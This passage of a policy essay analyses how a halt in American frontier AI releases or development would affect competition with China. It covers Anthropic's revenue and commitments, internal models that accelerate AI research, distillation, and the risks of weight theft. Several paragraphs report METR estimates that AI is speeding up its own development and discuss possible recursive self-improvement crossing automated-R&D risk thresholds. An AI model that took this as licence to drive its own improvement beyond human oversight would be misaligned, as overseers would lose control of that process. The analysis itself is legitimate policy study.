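If American providers stopped releasing models, the table would apply directly to foreign developers, and American companies would decide whether to keep selling existing models. Announcements about internal models would soften the effect by showing foreign developers what was possible. Smaller American developers would also lose access to new models and could turn to building on Chinese ones.

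Companies that stopped releasing models would soon have financial trouble. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's November securities filing, that the company had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

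Commitments on this scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Existing models could probably keep earning much of their current revenue for a few months, but customers would start to leave once foreign models were better, or nearly as good and much cheaper. If Anthropic withdrew its existing models too, it would save the cost of serving customers but would still owe much of the spending it had committed to. Investors or the government would have to replace up to $17 billion a quarter.

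If US providers stopped releasing models, the lost revenue would take time to reduce the compute available for research, because the data centres already exist. Research could even speed up at first, because researchers could use any chips that customers no longer needed. Todd wrote in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve demand, and he therefore doubted that its revenue could keep growing as fast as it had.

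A release stop would also affect the companies differently. Todd notes that revenue from Gemini is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Google could pay for AI research out of its other businesses for years, whereas Anthropic has little to sell besides its models. A long stop could therefore leave Google further ahead of its American competitors, even if the gap with China did not change.

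### Research with unreleased models

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Suppose American companies stopped releasing new models but kept selling existing ones, and their internal models kept gaining 14 points a year. After a year, those internal models would be 6 points ahead of the best Chinese model if g is 14, 11 points ahead if g is 7 and almost 15 points ahead if g is zero. The best released model might be Chinese by then, even though American companies would still have better models internally.

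Internal models might also speed up development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each employee contributes and marks the date when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. In one recurring internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025. Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

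METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how far such gains speed up the whole research process at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes 80% of it to help from AI.

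The evidence that progress has accelerated depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. In his view, the data on recent internal models rule that out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. If providers stopped releasing models, outsiders could miss an acceleration like this because they would have data only on the models already released.

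In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR employee Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculates how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra attributes progress to both more training compute and better methods. If compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If compute had supplied a third, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

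Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of researchers' work. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much work. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

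These figures depend heavily on the assumption that experiments and researchers' work matter equally. If experiments matter more, doubling the pace would take even more help from AI. METR's evidence also comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, and the evidence it found most informative is mostly secret. But even the lower estimate of 1.4 times would make an internal model valuable to the company that keeps it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

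Some observers in China see the same process behind the recent American lead. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁瑞峰 (2026) suggests that AI's growing ability to improve itself may now matter more than distillation. He notes that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the latest Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Part of the gap comes from an October change to the index, which added harder and less public tests. Kimi fell from fourth on the previous version to 12th on the new one.

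Foreign developers can use their own models for research too, so g should rise as those models improve. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead from self-improvement would last only if the returns were exponential. Otherwise, competitors would catch up soon after their own models could improve themselves. They think diminishing returns are more likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against their view. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company could use for research.

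### A development stop

If American providers stopped developing models, the effect on foreign developers would be nearly the same as if they only stopped releasing them. In both cases the best available American model would stop improving, and the last two columns of the table would give the time needed to pass it. Foreign developers would get slightly less help if development stopped, because there would be no new American papers or announcements about stronger models.

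The difference for American companies is much greater. Without new internal models, they would have no hidden lead, and any foreign developer that passed the public frontier would soon pass the full frontier too. After a year, China would be almost three points ahead with g at 7 and eight points ahead with g at 14.

If American companies stopped developing new models, they could at first keep selling their existing ones without paying for training runs and experiments, so some could become very profitable. But they would still need to grow to meet their spending commitments, and competition from better foreign models would eventually reduce the prices they could charge.

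American companies could also restart. If they did so after a year with g at 7 and returned to their old pace of 14 points a year, they would regain the lead in about five months, provided Chinese developers stayed at 7. With g at 14, they could catch up only by moving faster than before or by learning from Chinese models, as Chinese developers now learn from American ones.

### Would China slow down as well?

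This question became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that this "does not mean halting model training" and proposed that evaluators work inside the companies and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace, then seek an agreement with China. Companies would keep releasing models under his plan, so the arguments about it apply only partly to a complete stop, but they include most of what people have said about how China would respond.

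The essay *America First* argues that the US might be able to slow other countries' open models by acting alone, without a treaty. If Chinese progress follows the progress of public American models, slowing the American models would slow the others too. American companies could keep their lead because slower releases don't necessarily mean slower internal progress. The essay calls this speculation and says that someone should measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

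Arbel and Tokson support part of this argument. They say that AI knowledge leaks, so when the leader speeds up, its competitors often do too. Their main example is DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1. The same logic suggests that competitors would advance more slowly behind a slower leader. But they also think o1 shifted competition from chips to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate on their own. If so, at least some of the progress that American releases started would continue without them.

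Interconnected expects withholding models to have a much smaller effect. A delayed or restricted release would temporarily set back the independent developers that rely on distillation, and would have less effect on developers inside large technology companies. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese model, is one of the independent developers, so even a setback limited to Moonshot could slow improvement in the best Chinese model until another company overtook it.

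Interconnected also suggests that the United States might keep a competitor behind by letting some distillation continue, because a model that learns from another tends to remain weaker than its teacher. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA similarly argues that closing off access would persuade authoritarian governments to build frontier AI without American input, and she expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years in any case. If either is right, a stop would raise g in the model. That is plausible, but Chinese companies already have strong reasons to do original work, so it isn't clear how much harder they would try.

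### Would China overtake the United States?

Many American politicians assume that development would stall. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies the same argument to Amodei's slowdown plan.

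In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

Some people both warn that China would overtake and say that Chinese models copy American ones. These beliefs are compatible, although *America First* describes a tension between them. In the third row of the table, almost four-fifths of Chinese progress depends on American models, yet Chinese developers still pass a frozen frontier in ten months. Heavy dependence would slow China's progress, but only complete or nearly complete dependence would prevent it from overtaking.

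Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is compute, not a few months of research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could use part of its lead to work on safety, then match China's research pace with a fraction of its own chips.

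That estimate gives a rough idea of g. If research speed translated directly into ECI points, a Chinese developer working alone would gain about 7 points a year while an American one gained 14. This is only a guess, since the 1.9 comes from an assumption about how well research divides among more chips and AI workers. A rate of 7 points a year would place China in the second row, where progress halves but doesn't stop. Parrack's argument is about slower research, so it doesn't show that the United States would keep its lead if it stopped development.

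Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses similar reasoning to defend safety rules. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress, and that the rules under discussion in late 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. An American model could then be 9.8 times as large as its Chinese competitor rather than ten. This is a good answer to people who think any regulation would lose the race, but by the same estimate, stopping development would use up the whole advantage within two years.

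Other critics question how much overtaking would matter. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. His objection has no bearing on whether China would overtake the United States.

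### Would a stop leak or fall apart?

If American providers stopped releasing models, their stronger models would stay on American computers, where someone could steal them. Parrack says that an American lead would be "functionally illusory" if China could copy a model's weights or the methods behind it, and that American companies aren't on track to protect themselves against a determined government. Arbel and Tokson consider private companies' data centres an easier target than nuclear secrets.

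Theft would have a much larger effect than distillation. A developer with stolen weights could run the model immediately, without spending months training a student model. The gap would close in one step, so the table would no longer apply. A release stop would also make theft more attractive, since a foreign developer could no longer buy access to anything comparable. Parrack treats the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, because companies could use the time to improve their security.

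Keeping every company in the agreement would also be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if competitors near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. During a release stop, the first company to resume releases could win customers from the others with a model it had already built. The temptation to do so would grow as revenue fell and foreign models improved. Amodei's evaluators could check whether companies were still training models, but a lasting stop would probably need a law.

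Even a well-enforced American stop would be hard to maintain if China didn't join. When Amodei published his plan, he also urged the US government not to sell advanced chips to China. China's commerce ministry responded that his essay showed Washington's ambition to dominate AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

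Some of the people building Chinese models feel the same pressure to continue as their American competitors. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at specialist programming within a year. Liu keeps working because other companies would develop their models anyway, and because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. If American companies stopped releasing models, he would have more reason for that distrust.

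In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. The threat could give China a reason to negotiate, but it would also support Xiang's complaint. Its force would also depend on g, because Chinese developers would lose less by refusing if they could achieve more without American chips and models.
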